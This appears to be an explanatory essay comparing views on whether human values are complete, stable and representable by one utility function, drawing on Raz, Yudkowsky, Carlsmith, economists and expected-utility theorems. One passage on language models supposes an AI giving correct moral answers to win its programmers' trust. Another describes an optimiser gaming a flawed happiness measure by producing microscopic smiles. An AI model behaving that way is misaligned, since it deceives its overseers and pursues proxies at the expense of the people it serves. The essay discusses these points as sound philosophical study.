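# Are human values stable and reducible to one scale, or partial, historical and social?

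## What exactly is in dispute about human values?

Human values are the things people treat as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, and count as reasons when they choose. Ordinary examples are health, honesty, friendship, beauty and a good name. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether a person's values amount to a single ranking of everything she might choose, and whether that ranking stays the same over time. These questions have also become practical, because engineers who want an artificial intelligence (AI) to act on human values have to decide what it should learn.

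One view, the recoverable picture, is that human values are complex but stable and fit on one scale, and that someone with enough data could in principle learn them. The rival view, the partial picture, is that values leave some options unranked, vary with context, are continually reshaped by history, and exist partly in social practices.

Both pictures combine several claims, and writers who defend one claim often don't address the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, argues that no short rule could capture what people care about. This doesn't imply that what they care about never changes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that attempts to align an AI with "human rewards" presuppose preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". These are four separate charges, and a critic could be right about only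 some of them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, holds that most values depend on social practices, but he rejects the relativist conclusion that things are valuable only in societies that consider them valuable.

### Values, preferences and scales

A value is a reason for choosing, while a preference only ranks one option above another. Three travellers may all prefer the train to the plane, one because it is cheap, one because she is afraid of flying and one for the sake of the climate. If the train fare goes up, the first may switch to the plane while the other two still prefer the train. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this difference to criticise rational choice theory, the approach in economics that models people as doing whatever best satisfies their preferences. They argue that people arrive at preferences through reasons and values, which a ranking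 of options leaves out. They add that people frame many of these reasons in thick concepts, such as cruel, generous or honest, which describe and evaluate at once.

An ordinal scale ranks items from best to worst, while a cardinal scale also measures how far apart they are. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not say exactly how much longer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007). Values may also be possible to rank without being possible to measure exactly. Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, points out that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. So even if nobody can put a number on friendship, that does not rule out a single ranking of values.

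A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the order matters, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 20 and 300. A ranking is scalarizable if one number per option can represent it with nothing lost. Such a ranking must be complete, meaning that of any two options, either one is preferred or the two are exactly equal. This is because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are the same. Completeness is not quite sufficient, and the representation theorems of decision theory state the other conditions.

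"Human values" can also mean one person's values or everyone's. If one brother prefers city life to country life and the other prefers the reverse, each has a complete ranking of the two, but the family needs a rule for combining their rankings before it has one of its own. Evidence that people differ therefore doesn't show that any one person's ranking has gaps. Agreement doesn't rule out gaps either, since everyone might be unable to rank the same pair.

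### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Much of the modern discussion goes back to an example in Raz's earlier book, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. A person has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and would be equally successful in either. Music would give her a life of aesthetic value, while law would let her serve her fellow citizens. Neither career seems better to her, but they do not seem exactly equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one.

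The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Raz's definition: two options are incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value". Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" for the same thing, while Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common unit can measure precisely. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a more useful distinction. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. Incomparability is the stricter condition if there are positive relations besides better, worse and equal. Chang thinks there is one more, parity, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

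All these terms describe the careers, whereas a preferential gap is a fact about the chooser, who prefers neither option and does not regard them as equal. Her preferences need not match how the careers compare in value. She may have a gap merely because she has not thought hard enough, even though law would be better for her. Or she may firmly prefer music even though the careers are incommensurable.

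### Six questions about one choice

The dispute between the two pictures breaks up into at least six questions.

1. Are values complex?
2. Is the ranking they give complete?
3. Is it the same across contexts?
4. Is it stable over time?
5. Could anyone recover it from data?
6. Does its content depend on social practice?

Someone who fully accepts the recoverable picture answers yes to every question up to and including whether values can be recovered from data, and thinks social practice only teaches people what to value. Someone who fully accepts the partial picture agrees that values are complex but disputes most of the rest.

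Both sides agree that human values are complex, but this doesn't settle whether the options in a choice can always be ranked. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program able to specify them would be long. Yudkowsky supports it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, novelty, reputation and many more. Yudkowsky argues that these do not reduce to one another. The chooser's case already involves at least two of them, and a full account of what makes a musical or a legal life go well would run to many pages. However long that account was, she might still conclude from it that law is better, that music is better, or that nothing ranks them.

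Raz's value pluralism claims more than complexity does, but it too leaves open whether options can be completely ranked. Raz defines it as the view that there are many distinct values which are not forms of one supreme value, and that some of them are incompatible, so no single life can realise them all. Someone choosing between two careers that realise incompatible values loses something whichever she picks, but she could still know that the career she took was the better one.

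A single value would not guarantee a complete ranking either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang draws on John Stuart Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity to point out that one value can have several dimensions, and that options can fail to compare along them. Suppose the chooser cares only about pleasure, and expects rare but exalted pleasures from music and plentiful mild ones from law. She may still be unable to rank the two careers. Conversely, someone with many values can have a complete ranking. The philosopher James Griffin describes "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If beauty trumped service for her, she would choose music at once, without needing a rate of exchange between the two.

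Whether the chooser's ranking is the same across contexts depends on what counts as the same ranking. Chang argues that every comparison is made in terms of some value, which she calls the covering value. Whether chalk is better than cheese is not a definite question until someone adds "as a housewarming gift", and then cheese is better. The chooser might rank law first for financial security but find the careers unrankable for the sense of purpose they would bring. This is consistent, because she has answered two different questions. What matters in a choice can also change while a person is making it. In another of Chang's examples, someone choosing between a Hitchcock film and a Bach concert on wine glasses first asks which will be more pleasurable, cannot tell, and asks instead which is more novel.

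Dependence on the covering value is compatible with the view that values are recoverable, because one could learn a ranking for each covering value and record where each applies. It would be a problem for this view if the chooser ranked law above music when asked which career she would accept, but music above law when asked which she would refuse, with the careers, the facts and the covering value unchanged. Her preference would then be constructed, meaning that she forms it while answering and that it depends on how the question is put.

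A person's preferences can change while her values stay stable. If the chooser goes into law, discovers what the hours are like and wishes she had chosen music, her ranking of the two careers has changed, but she may have the same values and better information. Her values would have changed if, for instance, she had stopped caring whether her work served anyone. Values can change or stay stable whether or not they are complex, and whether or not they give a complete ranking. A person who cares only about pleasure at twenty and only about reputation at fifty may have had simple values and a complete ranking at both ages. Another may keep the same long list of values from youth to old age and never be able to say which of the two careers was better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat change as a separate difficulty for anyone building an AI to serve a single person, since it is unclear what aligning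 the system with her means once her preferences have changed.

Recovery from data is a question about the observer, and it has an unexpected connection with completeness. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour commonly use a model called Boltzmann rationality, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. It makes the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a number β that is zero for someone who chooses at random and grows without limit as she comes closer to always taking the best option. For the two careers, writing U for expected utility, this gives

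P(law) / P(music) = exp(β × (U(law) − U(music))).

Suppose that many people exactly like the chooser face her decision, and half of them go into law. The left-hand side is then 1, so for any β above zero the two utilities must be equal. The model can represent this only as a tie, not as a gap in the ranking, and it predicts that even the slightest improvement to the legal career will tip the odds towards law. An observer who relies on the model will therefore find a complete ranking whether or not the people he observes have one.

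This is a limitation of one model and does not show that incomplete rankings are unlearnable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list formats that can represent them, such as partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, and utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. Someone could therefore accept that rankings have gaps and still be confident of finding those gaps from data. Someone could also believe in a complete and stable ranking but doubt that it can be learned from data. Yudkowsky himself warns that complex values may be hard to learn from labelled examples, because the examples may never include the distinctions that matter.

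### Weak and strong readings of "historical" and "social"

Much of the apparent disagreement about history and society comes from sentences that have a weak and a strong reading.

The claim that history has shaped human values may mean only that they have a past. Nobody could have hoped to become a clarinettist before there were clarinets. People on both sides can accept this, since a ranking that took thousands of years to form might by now be fixed. The stronger reading is that the content of values still depends on their history and keeps changing. Raz believes this of what he calls cultural values, which people can realise only by knowing something about them and pursuing them. His example is the novel, which changed from its early Victorian to its mid-Victorian form as writers and readers altered their practices, and the standard for judging novels changed too. If clarinet playing is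 like that, the chooser cannot say exactly what she would be devoting her life to, because what counts as playing well may shift while she is learning.

Similarly, the claim that values are socially mediated may mean that people learn them from one another. The chooser learned to love music from teachers and recordings, and she could not appreciate a musical phrase without concepts that other people gave her. In Raz's terms, her access to the value depends on society. He allows that mountains would be beautiful whatever anyone's practices were, though people need a culture to appreciate them. The strong reading concerns the existence of values. Raz holds that some values exist only if practices sustain them or once did. He finds it hard to believe that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed, and holds instead that it came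 into being with the practice.

If Raz is right, the two careers fall on the strong side. The excellence of a clarinettist needs a musical tradition, and that of a lawyer needs courts and statutes. Raz exempts pure sensory pleasure, such as that of a warm, low note, along with natural beauty, freedom and the worth of persons. His claim is about what is worth valuing, not just what people treat as worth valuing. He considers a practice necessary but never sufficient for the values his claim covers, so a whole society can sustain a practice that is worthless or evil.

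A value can depend strongly on social practices and still be stable. The words "or once were" allow a value to outlast its practice. Raz says the forms of excellence of Greek tragedy still exist, though the practices around it disappeared long ago. He also mentions arts with rigid standards, such as the painting of Byzantine icons. If the clarinet had a tradition like that, its excellence would exist because of a practice but might stay the same for centuries, and a patient observer could learn it from the records.

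Raz also claims that practices often leave the values they sustain partly open, which is a problem for the recoverable picture. Two clarinet teachers may agree that tone and phrasing both matter but hold incompatible views of how they combine in a fine performance. Raz thinks that both may be right. One view may later become the standard, even though it was no better than the other. If so, we could not tell from any amount of data about clarinet playing today which view is the true account, because there is not yet a fact about which one is.

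## Why think that values are complex but stable and recoverable?

Some people think that human values are complex but stable, and that an observer could recover them, however long the full account would be. Raz's two clarinet teachers are a problem for this view only if there is sometimes nothing yet for an observer to find. Its supporters can draw on Yudkowsky's writings about what a machine would need to know about human values, and on the work of economists who treat tastes as fixed, which developed separately.

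### Many facts and no short formula

According to Yudkowsky, three narrower claims would together establish the complexity thesis: values contain many independent facts, no simple principle sums those facts up, and leaving out a small part can destroy most of the value. To illustrate the first claim, he imagines someone explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the person's answers adds something the earlier ones did not imply.

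He similarly tests the claim that people want one thing only for the sake of another. If we wanted freedom only because free people are happier, a machine that set vast numbers of brains to maximum happiness would give us everything we wanted, and we would have no reason to miss our freedom. Anyone who finds that outcome appalling cares about something besides happiness.

The case against reducing human values to a simple principle rests partly on counting. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^1000 strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer. At most about one string in 256^10, or roughly 10^24, can therefore have a program at least ten bytes shorter than itself. (Yudkowsky's figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is true but much weaker than it could be, because it fits a saving of ten bits.) This creates only a presumption that human values are complex,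 because nobody drew them at random from a pool of strings. The digits of pi also look patternless, yet a short program prints them. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no general proof that every reduction must fail, and points to past failures, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure.

Read strictly, the thesis might be false, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Yudkowsky allows that a very simple machine might identify human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. He therefore limits the thesis to methods that people could feasibly and acceptably use.

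In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how evolution could have made values so complex. Natural selection favours genes by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a gene spreads copies of itself, including copies that relatives carry. Early humans could not have aimed at this, because biologists only worked out the concept in the last century. Nor can an animal's brain foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring. But animals that liked the taste of fat left more descendants. So selection built separate rewards for food, sex, status, curiosity, helping siblings and much else, and Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards, which is why people enjoy chocolate and use contraception.

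This history gives some support to stability, because people share most of their genes and genes change slowly. It gives much less support to a single scale, since selection could have produced many rewards without fixing a rate of exchange between them. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also traces complex values to natural selection, but it rejects the idea that one function could capture them. Heylighen follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. An animal has to stay warm, fed and hydrated, and no amount of water makes up for freezing. Heylighen adds that the possible outcomes multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all, so nobody could specify a complete utility function. Even if he is right, a ranking might exist that nobody could write down. Similarly,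 White either can or can't force a win from any given chess position, though for most positions nobody will ever compute which.

### What happens if one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines minds that pursue nearly everything people value but lack one thing. A mind without boredom might find a single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He concludes that losing any one of several values would leave the future almost worthless, though he does not claim this of every value. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as such values. He also argues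 that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what supports this. He cites an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. That it would be terrible to delete consciousness tells us little about a typical small error. The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, on which a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Let U be the true utility function and V a slightly wrong one. Among familiar outcomes, those with high V tend to have high U as well. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, and there the correlation may disappear. If it does, learning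 that an outcome has the highest possible V tells us nothing about its U:

E[U | V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U].

The right-hand side is the average true utility of an outcome picked at random from the whole space, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone. Yudkowsky's example, which Heylighen retells, is an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles. Among people today, more smiles usually mean more happiness, but an AI that could rearrange matter at will would score highest by filling the universe with microscopic smiling faces.

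Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also observes that it would apply to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal future has almost no value. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree on a great deal with negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering. Taken to the limit, though, classical utilitarianism favors a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarianism favors an empty one. The argument even applies to one person over time, since reading a book or falling in love may alter her values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept these conclusions. They might be avoided if people would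 converge on similar values after reflection, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If values are fragile, it matters more whether they are stable and shared, but their fragility is no reason to think that they are.

### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Economists have a different motive for holding tastes fixed, which is that it forces them to look for other explanations of behaviour. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They do not mean that people always want to buy the same things. In their model a household maximises

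U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

The Zs are things households produce for themselves, such as the appreciation of music. Nobody sells them, but each has a "shadow price", the cost of producing one more unit. The function U stays the same, and people behave differently because shadow prices and incomes change.

Suppose a novice must listen to string quartets for two hours to get as much from them as a practised listener gets in one. Listening builds up what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, which lowers the price of appreciation, measured in time, so she consumes more of it. Most people would say she had acquired a taste for quartets. Stigler and Becker say that her taste is unchanged and that the price of satisfying it has fallen. Heroin use has the opposite effect, raising the price of each further unit of euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria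 is inelastic, meaning that it falls only a little when the price rises, he takes more of the drug and gets less euphoria from it.

They treat habit, advertising and fashion similarly. Habits save people from having to gather information and decide afresh. Advertisements change what people believe a product will do for them. Followers of fashion want social distinction, and must keep buying new things because other people's purchases erode it. When a society changes, the old adapt less than the young. This account explains the difference without assuming that the old are more attached to tradition. They have put more effort into learning the old ways and have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones.

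So a change in behaviour does not by itself show that values have changed. But this does not establish that values stay the same, and Stigler and Becker say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They claim that economists may usefully treat tastes as stable, and they want readers to judge this claim by its results. It yields some predictions, for instance that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption less if the addiction is harmful than if it is beneficial. But an economist who is free to add hidden costs and stocks of experience can reconcile almost any change with a fixed U. The model also does not represent people's reasons. A woman of sixty may love quartets for qualities she could not have recognised at twenty, and the equations are the same whether she has come to value something new or has got better at enjoying what she always valued.

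Their claim that tastes are alike across people is easier to doubt. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), which borrows their title, reports an experiment that measured risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people at a single point in time. Stigler and Becker could reply that the participants differed in experience, which again shows how many different findings the theory can accommodate.

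According to the economist Charles Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), people may have a stable preference ranking without knowing what it is, and can uncover it through practice and incentives to choose carefully. *Preference Discovery*, a later paper on the idea, opens with Dr Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham*, in which a character insists that he dislikes the dish until he tries it. If the hypothesis is right, beginners' inconsistent choices are mistakes about a ranking they already have, and should become rarer with experience. *The Construction of Preference* compares values, on this general view, to body temperature, which is there for people to perceive. Choices can be inconsistent even if the values behind them are definite, just as a poor thermometer can give scattered readings of a definite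 temperature.

However, people may never discover some of their preferences. Someone who wrongly expects to dislike oysters may never try them, whereas she would correct the opposite mistake by eating some. An observer could then study her choices for decades and learn only what she mistakenly expects. *Preference Discovery* warns that undiscovered preferences could confound choice data of all kinds. Experiments can test whether inconsistencies fade with practice, but even someone whose choices become perfectly consistent might have formed her ranking during the practice rather than discovered it.

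Plott acknowledges in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a respectable reason for using the theory in economics, but it is weaker support for the claim that each person has a settled ranking of everything she cares about.

### What language models have learned

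Yudkowsky denies that a programmer could write human values down as a simple, fixed goal, but his complexity thesis does not imply that machines cannot learn them. He exempts "meta" solutions, such as an AI that learns from labelled examples and asks about unclear cases, or coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

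Language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of human writing, have made the case for learning human values much stronger. Heylighen argues that they absorb values along with knowledge, including values that people rely on but cannot state. In 2023, some of Yudkowsky's readers argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, understood human values about as well as a thoughtful person, and that developers could use its judgements to train other systems. One of them added that if people's values come from the genome, they cannot be more complex than the genome, and that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. That limit applies only to what people inherit biologically. If Raz is right about music and law, much of the content of values lies in practices, although language models also learn from writing about those practices.

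The usual reply is that a system can understand values without being motivated by them. A swindler, for example, may know exactly what her victim cares about. Developers with a perfect description of human values would still have to build a system that acted on it, and those who make the argument from GPT-4 accept this. Yudkowsky also argues that we should be suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source, since it is more likely to be saying whatever makes its programmers trust it. This worry is weaker for a model whose answers have an obvious source in human writing, but it is still a reason not to infer a model's motives from its good answers.

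A model's good answers are also weak evidence of a single underlying scale. A model that learns from people who cannot rank the lawyer's career against the clarinettist's may learn the correct answer, that neither is better. Rival moral views also agree on most ordinary cases. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track across the city and then end in different towns. A model could judge well every case on which the systems agree, and we would still not know which system it followed, or whether people themselves had settled on one.

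### The premise that complexity does not supply

A short program can leave gaps in a ranking. For example, it might rank one career above another if the first is at least as good in both beauty and service and better in one of them, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. A table that assigns arbitrary scores to a million careers is far longer but has no gaps. A short program can also be inconsistent. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a comment thread under *Value is Fragile*, Wei Dai describes a tiny program that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No assignment of numbers to A, B and C can reproduce these choices, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. Another commenter replies that one can instead assign utilities to "choosing A when offered A or B" and so on. This works for any behaviour, so we learn nothing about what anyone values from the fact that such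 a function exists.

The fragility thesis doesn't fill the gap either, because its numerical form assumes a scale. Saying that an AI achieved 95 per cent of the possible value requires a way to measure value, not just to rank outcomes. A more modest version requires only the judgement that some futures are far worse than others, and someone with many preferential gaps could also make that judgement.

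The missing premise may be that the gaps are only apparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls an incomplete preference "uniquely resolvable" when there is exactly one way to complete it, typically because the person lacks knowledge or has not reflected enough. If all gaps were like this, a complete ranking would lie behind them. But the entry lists this as one of three major types, and notes that people often don't need a complete ranking. Someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four. Plott's hypothesis suggests that experience might resolve the gaps. Defenders of idealization say that reflection would resolve them, which also requires that reflection lead to the same ranking whatever its starting point or order.

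Another candidate premise is a common human nature. Commenters on *Value is Fragile* noticed how heavily Yudkowsky relies on the psychological unity of humankind, and one objected that it leaves plenty of room for variation. One could also argue that rationality demands a complete and consistent ranking, but this would be a claim about how people ought to choose, and they might not comply. These premises would not all support the same part of the view. Shared biology could keep people's drives constant for thousands of years without determining how much weight each drive gets against the others. A person could also have a complete ranking every day, but a different one each time.

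## What must be true for values to fit on a single scale?

A person can have a definite preference in every choice and still have values that don't fit on a single scale. Economists and mathematicians have worked out which patterns of preference do fit. Their results apply to preferences from any source, including evolution, upbringing and reflection.

In the simplest case there are finitely many options and nothing depends on chance. A ≽ B means that a person regards A as at least as good as B, A ≻ B that she prefers A, and A ~ B that she regards the two as exactly equal. A utility function can represent her preferences if they are complete and transitive, where transitive means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The function can score each option by the number of options she ranks below it. This also works for infinitely many options if one can number them first, second, third and so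 on. The nth option then adds 1/2ⁿ, instead of 1, to the score of each option ranked above it, which keeps the scores finite.

### Scores from gambles

Those scores record only an order. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal scale from a person's choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. They assumed four axioms.

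| Axiom | In symbols | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) | She can compare any two lotteries, even if her answer is that they are exactly equal. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Her comparisons fit together in one order and never lead her round in a circle. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good to her as the one in between. |
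| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0 | Her view of L and M stays the same when both come with an equal chance of getting N instead. |

Someone who meets all four conditions has a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

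E[u(L)] = p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + … + pₙu(Aₙ).

Suppose a musician ranks a place in an orchestra above teaching, and teaching above giving up music. We can assign the orchestra a utility of 1 and giving up music a utility of 0. To find the utility of teaching, we look for a gamble between those two outcomes that she considers exactly as good as teaching for certain. Completeness ensures that she can compare every such gamble with teaching, and continuity ensures that one of them is exactly as good. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of the orchestra and a 0.3 chance of giving up music, the utility of teaching is 0.7.

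Someone now offers her a coin toss between teaching and giving up music. By independence, she can replace teaching with the gamble she finds equally good, so the toss is worth the same to her as a 0.35 chance of the orchestra. If she is then offered a 0.4 chance of the orchestra instead, transitivity requires her to prefer it to the toss.

The figure of 0.7 depends on an arbitrary choice of zero and unit, as a temperature in Celsius does. Adding a constant to all her utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes none of her choices. The theorem therefore gives no way to add her utilities to anyone else's. The figure describes which gambles she would accept, so it does not imply that teaching gives her seven-tenths of the joy of an orchestra. A more cautious musician who loved teaching no more than she does might have a figure of 0.9.

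Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences would satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Someone may prefer a spoonful of milk to a spoonful of sugar but still take sugar rather than milk in her coffee, because the ingredients affect one another in the cup. The outcomes of a lottery don't affect one another, because only one of them happens, and this is the main reason for thinking that a rational person's preferences over lotteries would satisfy the axiom.

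### When two values fit on one scale and when they do not

None of the axioms limits how many things a person values. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job that pays 12,000 a month with 20 days of holiday and one that pays 15,000 with 10 days. If a day of holiday is worth 400 of monthly pay to her, the first job scores 12,000 + 8,000 = 20,000 and the second 15,000 + 4,000 = 19,000, so she takes the first. She still cares about two things, and the score is not a third thing she wants more than either. Her rate of exchange need not be constant, since the fifth day of holiday may matter more to her than the thirtieth. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) starts from a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, which gives general conditions under which a complete ranking has a continuous utility function. These conditions allow rates of exchange to vary.

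Giving one value absolute priority over another, as in Griffin's "trumping", can prevent a single scale. In a lexicographic ranking, a person orders options as a dictionary orders words. She looks first at beauty, say, and considers service only when two options are equally beautiful. Her ranking is complete and transitive. But if beauty and service can each take any value between 0 and 1, no utility function represents her ranking. To see why, write (x, s) for an option with beauty x and service s, and suppose such a function u existed.

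1. At each level of beauty x, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0). So u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is an interval of numbers between them.
2. If y is even slightly greater than x, she prefers (y, 0) to (x, 1). The whole interval for y therefore lies above the whole interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Because the intervals do not overlap, each has a rational number to itself.
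4. One can arrange all the rational numbers in a list, first, second, third and so on. No such list can include every level of beauty between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few rational numbers to go round, and u cannot exist.

The proof depends on beauty varying continuously. If she scored beauty and service in whole numbers from 0 to 9, then 10 × beauty + service would reproduce her ranking exactly, because one extra point of beauty would add 10 to the total, while service could add at most 9.

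When outcomes are uncertain, giving one value absolute priority over another can violate continuity, even with only three outcomes. Suppose a person puts beauty absolutely ahead of service. Outcome A has beauty 1 and service 0, B has beauty 0 and service 1, and C has neither. She ranks A above B and B above C, and she ranks lotteries by expected beauty first. She therefore prefers a gamble between A and C to the certainty of B if it gives her any chance of A, even one in a billion. If it gives her no chance of A, she gets C, which she ranks below B. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good to her as B, and none is.

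Someone who gave her own survival absolute priority over convenience would never cross a road to buy a newspaper. People cross roads for newspapers every day, so survival does not have absolute priority for most of them, even if they would say it does. But someone with such a lexicographic ranking could still compare any two options, and an observer could learn her ranking and record it with two numbers per option, using the second only to break ties in the first. She would be a counterexample to the single scale but not to any other part of the recoverable picture.

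### Many functions in place of one

McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it is "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom is even a convenient idealization. They also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that all the axioms are implausible as descriptions of people, but that completeness alone is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Whether a rational person must have complete preferences is a separate question from what happens to the mathematics without the axiom.

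Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that utility would then have many dimensions, but they did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem of this kind. They drop completeness and keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. A person who meets these conditions may have no single utility function, but she has a set U of them such that

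L ≽ M if and only if E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U.

If a set of utility functions represents a person's preferences, one lottery is at least as good as another for her only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give lottery L a higher expected utility and others give lottery M a higher one, she has a preferential gap between them. If all the functions order the lotteries in the same way, she has no gaps, and the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

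Suppose that Raz's chooser between music and law cares about creativity and security, and that the clarinettist's career scores 9 for creativity and 4 for security, while the lawyer's scores 4 and 9. She multiplies creativity by a weight w and security by 1 − w, then adds the results. Suppose also that she can only narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Weight on creativity | Clarinettist (9, 4) | Lawyer (4, 9) | Lawyer with more security (4, 9.5) |
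|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Law is better at a weight of 0.4 and music at 0.6, so neither career is at least as good as the other at every weight. Raising the lawyer's security to 9.5 improves the legal career at every weight, but music is still better at 0.6. If 0.5 were the only weight, the two original careers would tie, and the same improvement would make law better. Raz's example relies on this difference between a gap and exact equality, which no single utility function can reproduce.

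Even with the gap, she cannot rank the careers however she likes. A legal career with creativity 6 and security 9 would beat music 7.8 to 6 at the lowest weight and 7.2 to 7 at the highest. It would win at every weight in between, because each career's score changes at a constant rate as the weight rises. Raising security alone could not settle the ranking on a ten-point scale, because security would have to reach 11.5.

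Fixing the weight at 0.5 would put her preferences on one scale and respect all of them, since a career that scores higher across the whole range of weights also scores higher at 0.5. According to *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), an earlier version of the paper by Dubra and colleagues, a single function of this kind always exists under their axioms, but nobody can recover the original preferences from it. The function for 0.5 gives the two careers equal scores and puts the improved legal career above music, a preference she does not have, so her ranking is not scalarizable.

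The single scale can also rule out options that she might reasonably choose. Suppose a third career, teaching music, scores 6.4 on both values. Teaching scores higher than music at a weight of 0.4 and higher than law at 0.6, so neither career beats it at every weight. But at any given weight, either music or law scores at least 6.5, so an adviser using a fixed weight would never recommend teaching, even though she does not prefer either alternative to it.

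The set U represents her preferences, but its functions need not exist separately in her head. The two functions for 0.4 and 0.6 give exactly the same preferences as the infinitely many functions for the whole range, and preferences alone cannot show which set is right. The functions may even belong to different people. As the 2002 version points out, a group that ranks one option above another only when no member objects will usually have an incomplete ranking, even if every member's own ranking is complete. The two brothers who disagree about city life are a group of this kind.

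A gap may also come from beliefs rather than values. McCarthy and colleagues note that some models represent incomplete beliefs, some represent incomplete tastes, and some represent both. The chooser might know exactly how much creativity matters to her but be unable to put a probability on earning a living as a clarinettist.

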